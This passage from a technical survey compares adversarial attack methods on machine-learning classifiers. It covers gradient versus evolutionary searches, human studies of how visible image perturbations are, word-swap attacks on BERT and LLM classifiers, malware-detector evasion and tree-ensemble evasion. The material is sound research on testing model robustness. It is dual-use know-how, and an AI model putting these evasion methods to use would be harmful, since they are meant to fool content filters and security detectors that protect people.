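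| Norm | Passes | Matches or beats AutoAttack on the whole curve | Matches or beats it at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 4,000 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 4,000 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 12,000 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 12,000 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison at the standard ε is more reliable. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so its accuracy curve was interpolated linearly between ten budgets. Where the true curve falls below those lines, the interpolation understates AutoAttack's strength, which matters because many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point. At the standard ε, the 12,000-pass ensembles left accuracy an average of 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did in ℓ2 and 0.6 points lower in ℓ1, but 0.2 points higher in ℓ∞.

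All seven attacks in the pool use gradients, so on these 13 models a tester could replace AutoAttack with a gradient-only suite and lose almost nothing, even in ℓ∞. The small ℓ∞ deficit may not come from omitting Square Attack, because the ℓ∞ ensemble uses only 100 of its 12,000 passes on targeted runs, while AutoAttack runs targeted versions of both APGD and FAB against nine classes each.

The result doesn't extend to models that mask their gradients. Most of the 30 models come from RobustBench, which had already excluded the models most likely to do so. The optimality score can't detect masking, because it compares each ensemble with the best perturbations found by the same pool. If a model's gradients misled all seven attacks equally, the ensemble would still score close to 100 per cent, and the model would rank as one of the most robust. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its pool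 doesn't faithfully evaluate such defences, and suggests adding black-box attacks.

### When would a gradient-free check be redundant?

The missing experiment would run a gradient-only attack suite on the models that RobustBench excludes, along with MNIST models and k-winners-take-all. Researchers would choose the loss, the stand-ins and the number of random draws for each defence before seeing any gradient-free results. They would then attack each surviving image with 5,000 more passes of Square Attack and, separately, with 5,000 more passes of gradient restarts, and count the new errors from each.

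If Square Attack found no more errors than the extra restarts on any type of defence, the gradient-free check would be redundant for a tester who repairs gradients carefully. A gain of a few tenths of a point on ordinary adversarially trained models wouldn't be enough to decide the question, because SPSA already added 0.2 per cent there. The test should also include testers who don't know how the defence works, as is the case for everyone using automatic evaluation. For them, a gradient-free attack may still be worth half the computation if it catches one badly overestimated model in fifty, which is about how often k-winners-take-all appeared in Croce and Hein's sample.

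## How visible are the perturbations?

If the changes to an image are visible, ordinary measures such as manual review may stop the attack. The norm and the budget limit how much of the image can change and by how much. Within those limits, the search method determines the pattern of the changes, and people notice some patterns far more easily than others.

### The marks each search leaves

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a gradient attack typically changes almost every pixel by a small amount, because the sign step moves each coordinate as far as ε allows. The result looks like faint grain. This look comes from the norm, not the use of gradients. With an ℓ0 objective, a gradient attack such as σ-zero strongly changes only a few pixels.

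Square Attack can work within the same ℓ∞ budget, but it leaves vertical stripes and solid squares. These are easier to see than grain, because the eye partly blends neighbouring pixels. Suppose ε = 8/255. Over an 8-by-8 block, changes with random signs typically average out to about 1/255, while a solid square keeps the full 8/255. Two neighbouring stripes with opposite signs also shift by 16/255 relative to each other, along a sharp edge. (Gradient perturbations are smoother than random noise, so the real difference is smaller than this.)

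The one-pixel attack, which uses differential evolution, can change a single pixel to any colour. That pixel is one of 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image and one of 50,176 in a 224-by-224 photograph, where it is easy to miss unless it falls on a plain background.

A hard-label attack such as HopSkipJump starts with a heavily distorted image and reduces the distortion as it makes more queries, so how visible the perturbation is depends on when the attacker stops.

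### Sizes at equal success

Researchers can isolate the effect of the search method only by comparing attacks that use the same norm on the same model and succeed equally often. The untargeted CIFAR-10 tests of ZOO meet these conditions. Estimating the gradient instead of computing it made the perturbations in those tests 11 or 31 per cent longer, depending on the update rule.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) reports a much larger gap between two evolutionary searches, CMA-ES and a genetic algorithm. Both attacks used only the network's output labels, minimised ℓ1 and made 720 queries per image. Both fooled an MNIST network on all 100 test digits, but CMA-ES changed each pixel by an average of 3.1 per cent of the brightness range, against 16.9 per cent for the genetic algorithm. On a second network the averages were 1.6 and 12.2 per cent.

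A third attack, which also needs the model's scores, averaged only 2.2 per cent on the first network. But it failed on 11 per cent of digits, probably those that need the largest changes, and the average may leave them out.

### What the norms leave out

An ℓp norm combines the sizes of the changes regardless of where they are, so shuffling the entries of δ leaves it the same, even if this breaks a pen stroke into scattered specks.

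Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares an MNIST 3 with a 7 that differs from it in only 63 pixels. The distance between them is 35.0 in ℓ1 and 4.86 in ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels of the 3 by 0.25 gives larger distances, 196 in ℓ1 and 7 in ℓ2, although people can usually still read the digit. Only in ℓ∞ is the altered 3 closer to the original than the 7 is, with a distance of 0.25 compared with 1.0 for the 7. Goodfellow notes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

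Lp-norms can either overstate or understate how visible a perturbation is. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point to earlier work in which slightly shifting and rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog made a network label it a cat. The two pictures look alike, but almost every pixel value differs, and the ℓ2 distance between them is at least 15.83.

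Their own experiments tested the opposite case, in which a small norm hides a large visible difference. They recruited 399 people and gave each person 25 images to label, with ten possible answers. Separate groups saw the original images, adversarial images that were not meant to mislead people, and images with a similar norm that were meant to mislead both people and the model. The table shows how often people chose the right label:

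| Norm and data | Size of change | Originals | Not meant to mislead people | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand for the last column of the MNIST test. For CIFAR-10, both sets of altered images came from gradient attacks on the same model. The attacks differed only in whether they aimed for a high or a low structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this choice alone changed people's accuracy from 79 to 36 per cent, so neither the norm nor the type of search determines how an altered image looks.

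The CIFAR-10 budgets were large, though. An ε of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 length of 6 is more than three times the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. The test is also lenient in that someone can recognise a frog and still see that the picture has been altered.

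### Do people notice the change?

Later studies asked people whether an image had been altered. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed each of 330 participants 50 bird photographs, consisting of ten originals and copies of each perturbed at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People missed almost all the changes at 1/255, but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80 per cent at 8/255. They flagged so few images at 1/255 that they cannot simply have been calling everything altered. However, seeing five versions of the same bird probably made the task easier.

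*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection at a larger budget. It tests M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images. They flagged 42 per cent of the perturbed images at ε = 16/255 and 27.4 per cent at 8/255, where they also made more mistakes on clean images. The two studies differ too much in their attacks, photographs and instructions to give a single threshold of visibility.

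A second test in the same work compared four attacks at ε = 16/255. The researchers showed ten participants 40 images each, told them that half were clean, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. All 40 were in fact perturbed. Participants picked 84 per cent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, and about 30 per cent from each of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because they had to pick half the images, the four rates had to average 50 per cent, so the rates show only relative visibility, not how often people would notice each attack. Even so, they show that attacks with the same ε can differ considerably in visibility.

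The difference was even larger for adversarial patches, which confine the change to one region of the image. *IAP* (2025) describes a patch attack that takes visibility into account when choosing the location and the perturbation. Twenty-eight people with a machine-learning background compared clean and altered images side by side. They identified 4.2 per cent of IAP's patches and 94.5 per cent of those from a baseline, MPGD.

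### Perceptual measures in a gradient attack

An attacker can replace the norm with a measure that is closer to human vision, and can still follow gradients if the measure is differentiable. SSIM is differentiable, so Sharif and colleagues could build it into PGD. But SSIM has serious faults. A photograph of a horse and a copy with a small geometric change scored only 0.36 out of 1. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

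Learned perceptual distances use a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The best-known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). The network processes both images, and the distance is a weighted sum of the differences between its internal activations:

D(x, x′) = Σₗ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′))‖₂².

Here φₗ(x) is the normalised list of activations at layer l, wₗ is a list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (The standard version also averages over positions in the image.) Researchers fit the weights to people's judgements of which of two altered images looks closer to an original. An attacker who allows a perceptual distance of at most η can then maximise

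L(x + δ) − λ max(0, D(x, x + δ) − η).

The penalty is zero while the image stays within η and grows as the image moves beyond it. If the final image is too far away, the attacker raises λ and tries again. Each step needs the gradients of both D and L, so it takes more computation than an ordinary PGD step.

Because D comes from a neural network, the search can exploit that network too, and may lower D without making the perturbation any less visible to people. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, cites evidence that standard perceptual metrics don't always match human perception. It screens participants for colour blindness and checks that they understand the task before collecting their judgements.

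### Letting people steer the search

Evolutionary search has a real advantage when the measure of visibility has no derivative. A person can pick the most similar of several images but can't supply a gradient, and CMA-ES needs only to know which candidates to keep. Salamati and colleagues used this to put a person inside the search:

1. CMA-ES generates a population of altered images, and the attacker queries the model on each.
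2. The program blacks out every image that the model still classifies correctly.
3. The person looks at the original and picks the remaining images that most resemble it.
4. CMA-ES updates its mean and covariance from those choices, and the process repeats.

When the search could only darken the red, green and blue channels, it had three unknowns, and three rounds were enough, with 20 images and five choices per round. Changing individual pixels took 100 to 180 rounds with four images each, so one adversarial image could require 180 decisions from the same person.

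Salamati and colleagues also checked whether people agree on what looks similar. Twenty volunteers looked at ten source images, each with up to 20 altered versions, and picked the five closest to each source. A volunteer's selection differed from the group average by a mean of 0.73 images, while the five closest by ℓ1 differed from it by 1.18. With 20 versions to choose from, a random selection would differ by 3.75. People agreed well with one another, and ℓ1 was a fairly good guide to their choices.

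The evidence that human guidance improves the results is weaker. Salamati and colleagues thought the images from the human-guided search looked better than those from the ℓ1 search, but called this a subjective impression. A blind comparison by people who had not taken part would have been a better test.

They also attacked MNIST networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. On the network trained with ε = 0.1, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10 per cent of digits and CMA-ES on 73.3 per cent. But the sign method had to stay within ε, while CMA-ES could make any change that left the digit readable. These networks were therefore vulnerable to changes outside the limit they were trained for, but the comparison doesn't show that evolutionary search is stronger within that limit.

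Attackers who use gradients can get some of the same benefit by collecting human judgements once and training a distance measure on them. Asking people during the search is most useful when no existing measure predicts their judgements well, and it is practical only if the attacker has enough time.

### Photographic filters

A large numerical change can look natural if it affects the whole image consistently. In Salamati and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, altering individual pixels changed the image by an average of 1.02 per cent, and darkening the colour channels changed it by 17 per cent. Both methods fooled the model on every image. Viewers may attribute a darker or warmer photograph to different lighting, while a much smaller change caused by noise can look like damage.

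Baia, in *One-for-Many*, a doctoral thesis, builds an attack from imitations of ten Instagram filters. Each filter f produces

x′ = (1 − α)x + αβf(x),

where β scales the filtered image and α sets how much of it to mix with the original. A genetic algorithm chooses a sequence of three to six filters, and an evolution strategy inside it tunes α and β for each filter. The attack uses only labels and at most 1,610 queries. Its success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs were:

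| Number of filters | MobileNet-v1 | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.6% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 95.9% | 95.6% |

These results are probably due more to the filters than to evolution. The search gives a candidate a fitness of 1 if the model makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. Until the first success, every sequence scores 0, so selection can't favor any of them and the search is close to trying filters at random.

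Baia measured image quality with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a photograph from 1 to 10. The altered images averaged 5.13 to 5.15 and the originals 5.17 to 5.19. NIMA doesn't compare the altered image with the original, so an unrelated photograph of similar quality would score just as well. The scores are evidence that the altered images look like ordinary photographs, but they don't measure how noticeable the changes are.

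For an attack on a model that recognises emotions in faces, Baia added SSIM as a second objective, so that the search would also favour images close to the original. SSIM has a gradient, so this addition alone doesn't require evolutionary search. Evolutionary search is better suited to choosing which filters to apply and in what order, because that problem is discrete.

### Images with no original

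Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, go further and do without a starting image. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a class label and a list of random numbers into a new image. The possible lists form the generator's latent space. An evolutionary algorithm varies the list, which has 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10, and looks for images that the classifier gets wrong. The more successful of its two fitness functions is

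1 − |p₁ − p₂| + 1 − p(k),

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and k is the class that the generator was told to draw.

With this function, the classifier was wrong on 35 per cent of the MNIST images and 75 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. These are shares of all the images the search generated, so they aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates. A search that keeps returning to the same weakness can produce many near-copies that each count as a success. With the same number of evaluations, the algorithm found 28 per cent more errors on MNIST and 36 per cent more on CIFAR-10 than a local search with restarts.

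These images are arguably new inputs rather than perturbations. They have no original x, so there is no δ to measure, and k is only the class requested from the generator. If the generator was given the class "aeroplane" but produced something closer to a bird, a classifier that labels it "bird" is not wrong. The fitness function makes this more likely because it rewards images that the classifier scores similarly for two classes, and people may find some of those ambiguous too. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the images were recognisable to the human eye, but they describe no test with people, and the search produced millions of images.

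The objection is weaker for filtered photographs, because a person can compare the result with the original. Sharif and colleagues' labelling test would show whether people still recognise the object, and if they do, the classifier is wrong. An attacker trying to get a particular photograph past a content filter has no use for a newly generated one, but someone looking for weaknesses in a classifier may learn from both kinds of image.

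### Visibility, queries and success

Redgrave and Czajka measured model accuracy at the same budgets as in their human study, using AutoAttack. The success rates below follow from their average accuracies for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs:

| ε | Success, undefended model | Success, PGD-trained model | How often people spotted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 99.8% | 20% | Almost never |
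| 2/255 | 100% | 36% | Seldom |
| 4/255 | 100% | 61% | More than half the time |
| 8/255 | 100% | 87% | Over 80% of the time |

An attacker who has the undefended model's weights can almost always fool it with a nearly invisible change. Against the defended model, the attacker can succeed on most images only with changes that most people in the study noticed. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The PGD-trained model classified 34.6 per cent of the unaltered birds correctly, compared with 73.7 per cent for the undefended model.

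An attacker without the weights also needs more queries to keep the change small. A hard-label attacker can keep querying to bring the image closer to the original. A score-based attacker usually fixes ε in advance, and a small ε leaves fewer successful perturbations to find. In the BlackboxBench tests, Square Attack failed on most images at ε = 1/255, even with 10,000 queries per image.

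## Text, program files and decision trees

Most of the attacks described so far change pixel values by small amounts. Text and program files can't be changed this way, because there is nothing halfway between two words or two machine instructions. The inputs to a decision tree can be changed by small amounts, but nearly all such changes leave its output the same. Gradients are therefore less useful for attacks on text and programs, and useless for attacks on decision trees.

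### Scoring a swap with the gradient

A text classifier can receive each word as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The entry for the word itself is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing word a with word b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues estimate the effect of the swap on the loss as

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a,

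using the derivatives at that word's position. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every swap at every position. The formula also works for characters. In a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70, trying each swap on the model would take 13,800 forward passes.

HotFlip uses beam search to make several changes. At each step, the attacker keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, and makes one more swap in each.

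The estimate is the linear term of the Taylor expansion, which is reliable only for small steps. But every swap has an ℓ2 length of √2, so the attacker can't take a smaller one. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model describes each word by two numbers and adds them up over the text to get P and Q. It calls a review positive if z = 3 max(0, P) + Q is above zero. For the review "quite funny film", P = 0.2 and Q = 0.3, so z = 0.9. The attacker wants z to fall below zero and has one possible replacement for each word:

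| Swap | Change in P | Change in Q | Predicted fall in z | Actual fall | New z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quite → rather | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| funny → amusing | −1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| film → picture | 0 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

"Amusing" has the best linear score, but it leaves the review positive, while "picture" would have caused an error. The prediction for "amusing" holds for only the first fifth of the move, until P reaches zero and the slope disappears. An attacker changing an image could stop there and recompute the gradient, but no word lies at that point. The Hessian wouldn't help either, because it is zero on both sides of the kink. A simple remedy is to run the model on the few swaps with the best scores and keep the most effective one.

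HotFlip was very effective when it changed characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to attack a network that sorts news articles into four topics, changing at most 10 per cent of the characters. The network gave a wrong topic with at least 90 per cent confidence on more than 90 per cent of the articles. HotFlip was much less effective when it replaced whole words. When replacements had to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly.

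### Searching over combinations of words

If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered texts. Ten words with four replacements each give about 9.8 million.

Greedy search avoids most of them. The attacker deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model relies on it, then goes through the words in order of importance, choosing the most damaging replacement for each. For the ten-word text, this takes at most about 50 queries. A slower version tries every remaining word at every step, which could take about 220 queries.

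Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm instead. Crossover takes each word from one parent or the other, as it does with pixels, but mutation has to produce a plausible sentence:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in an embedding space, where each word is a point and synonyms lie near one another.
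2. Find the eight nearest neighbours and discard any that are too far away.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the surrounding words.
4. Query the target model on each, and keep the one that most raises the probability of the class the attacker wants.

With 60 texts and up to 20 generations, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of film reviews and changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average. Applying the mutation greedily to a single text succeeded on 52 per cent of reviews and changed 19 per cent of the words. The single-text search probably made far fewer queries, which would explain some of the gap.

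Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but each member, or particle, remembers the best text it has reached. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give each particle a velocity v for every word, which sets the probability of copying that word from a better text, 1/(1 + exp(−v)). Each round has four steps:

1. Update the velocities.
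2. With a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run, copy words from the particle's own best text.
3. With a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, copy words from the best text that any particle has found.
4. Sometimes replace a random word, but less often as the text moves further from the original.

The search therefore explores widely at first and later gathers around the best text. The velocity update is

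v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(I₁ + I₂),

where ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2. I₁ compares the particle's word with the one in its own best text, and I₂ with the one in the swarm's best text. Each is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. This sign is probably a misprint, because it makes a particle less likely to copy a word exactly where copying would change something. Starting from v = 0 with ω = 0.8, two mismatches give a copying probability of 0.40, and reversing the sign gives 0.60.

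Zang and colleagues compared the searches using the same synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. On short film reviews, particle swarm search fooled BERT, a widely used language network, 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for the genetic algorithm and 64.6 per cent for greedy search. It also did best in their five other tests. Giving particle swarm search a source with more than three times as many replacements per word raised its success rate to 91.2 per cent, a much larger gain than its lead over the genetic algorithm.

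### Comparing the searches fairly

New text attacks often change both the search method and the allowed replacements, so a higher success rate may come from looser rules. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) kept the rules the same for every search method. The table shows their results against BERT, with WordNet synonyms as replacements and no limit on queries. Query counts are averages per successful attack, and Yelp reviews are generally much longer than the film reviews.

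| Search | Yelp success | Queries | Film review success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy, all words at every step | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

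When Yoo and colleagues limited every search to the same number of queries, the ranked greedy searches did best on reviews at small limits. The full greedy search and beam search did better than them at larger limits, while the genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind. The limit for Yelp went up to 20,000 queries, which is fewer than particle swarm needed on average to get its lead in the table. On pairs of short sentences, ranking the words first didn't help enough to justify the extra queries.

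The gradient was of little help in choosing which words to attack. Ranking words by deleting or masking each one did at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 tests. But this ranking uses the gradient only to measure how sensitive the model is to each word, whereas HotFlip also uses it to choose the replacement.

These results are from 2020, and later work has reduced the number of queries greedy search needs. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, first delete whole sentences to find the most important one, then test words within it. On long film reviews, this reduced the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 425 to 362. The success rate was 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for ordinary greedy search.

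Evolutionary search looks stronger in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady. Their genetic algorithm reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2 to 19.5 per cent, while two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T, reduced it to 36.5 and 59.8 per cent. But the genetic algorithm changed 21 per cent of the words, compared with 14 for BAE and 12 for A2T, and used 133 queries, compared with 63 and 18. It also had no constraint on similarity of meaning or part of speech, so the comparison has the fault that Yoo and colleagues warned about.

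*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attacks that receive only the predicted label and are limited to 100 queries. The paper's own attack first looks for a small group of words that keeps the label the same when other words change, then replaces the words in that group. It changed BERT's prediction on 47.5 per cent of film reviews, compared with 38.5 per cent for a local search, 37.6 per cent for a gradient-based attack and 36.6 per cent for a genetic algorithm. The query limit restricts population methods because evaluating two generations of 60 texts, the population size in Alzantot and colleagues' attack, would exceed it.

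Liang and colleagues also tested these attacks on larger language models used as classifiers, and their own attack did best in 14 of 15 tests. The order of the other attacks varied with the model and the data, so the ranking of attack families doesn't hold reliably across them. Liang and colleagues didn't test white-box attacks, so their results don't show how well attacks using exact gradients would do.

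### Meaning and grammar

Readers can see any change to a text, so a perturbation has to be limited by how much it changes the meaning. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a review, the classifier should change its answer. Researchers try to exclude such cases by limiting how many words change, requiring each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, and comparing embeddings of the whole text before and after the change. They check fluency with a grammar checker or a language model.

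Readers easily notice misspellings but can often still understand the text. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' test, people classified the original news articles with a median accuracy of 87.5 per cent and the altered ones with 85.7 per cent.

Changing words is riskier, and the evidence conflicts on how often people still give the altered text its original label. In a study by Alzantot and colleagues, volunteers gave altered reviews the original label 92.3 per cent of the time. When Zang and colleagues ran the same attack on much shorter reviews, people agreed with the original label on only 65.5 or 74.5 per cent of the altered texts, depending on the target model, compared with 90 per cent of unaltered reviews. One changed word matters more in a short review, which may explain much of the difference.

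Zang and colleagues then loosened the genetic attack's limits. Its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2 to 83.5 per cent, but the share of altered texts that kept their label fell from 74.5 to 56.5 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives valid errors on about 49 per cent of reviews before the change and 47 per cent after it, so the change did not produce more valid errors. Against an older type of network, the same calculation gives an increase from 44 to 54 per cent.

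The search method can also affect the quality of the adversarial texts under the same rules. Yoo and colleagues found that beam search changed the fewest words, and that texts with fewer changes were generally closer in meaning to the original. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a beam search that collects several successful texts and returns the one most similar to the original, whereas greedy search stops at its first success.

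### Programs that must still run

A malware detector reads a program file and predicts whether the program is harmful. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) state in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* that a perturbation must leave the file executable and its behaviour unchanged. Even the smallest change to one byte of an instruction can break the program, so a change's numerical size is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. Attackers therefore insert or alter bytes that don't affect what the program does.

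Evolutionary search suits this constraint because it can combine edits that should each preserve the program's behaviour and discard any combination that fails a test. A gradient attack may find a direction that lowers the detector's score but does not correspond to any working program.

The constraint doesn't rule out gradients, however. Aryal and colleagues describe an early gradient attack on a convolutional detector, which is possible because an attacker has a fairly free choice of values for bytes the program never uses. They also describe an attack that used reinforcement learning to get past detectors built from decision trees. The constraint is therefore a reason to use any search that can work from the detector's output, not evolutionary search in particular.

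### Decision trees have no slope

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x₁ is below 0.6, and outputs the number stored at the end of the path. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Small changes to x usually leave every test result the same, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. This is like an extreme case of gradient masking, but it comes from the model's basic structure.

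As an invented example, take three trees that each ask one question and output −1 for yes and +1 for no:

- Is x₁ below 0.6?
- Is x₁ below 0.8?
- Is x₂ below 0.7?

The input is (0.5, 0.5), so the total is −3, and the model makes an error if the total rises above zero. The attacker has to change two answers. These are the two best ways:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
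| Raise x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.224 | 0.2 |

Hundreds of trees have too many combinations of answers to list. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) finds the smallest perturbation by mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising over a mixture of whole-number and continuous variables. Each question gets a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Linear constraints keep the answers consistent with the trees and with each other. For example, any x₁ below 0.6 is also below 0.8, so the variable for the first question can't exceed the variable for the second. Another constraint requires the total to cross the decision threshold, and the solver minimises the size of the perturbation under these constraints.

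When the solver finishes, it proves that no smaller perturbation exists, which none of the gradient or evolutionary attacks can do. But finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore gives each attack a time limit. In a test on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were consistently the easiest models to fool, despite competitive accuracy.

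The choice of norm also matters for defence. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) cites evidence that training a tree ensemble to resist ℓ0 perturbations made it weaker against ℓ1 and ℓ2 ones.

It also describes a zeroth-order attack that works on trees because, like Sign-OPT, it minimises the distance to the decision boundary. In the example, raising x₁ and x₂ equally reaches an error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.283, and gradually turning the search direction towards x₂ shortens this to 0.224. An attacker who starts by changing x₁ alone reaches an error at 0.3, and any small turn towards x₂ increases the distance. A local search would stop there, while the exact solver would find the shorter perturbation.
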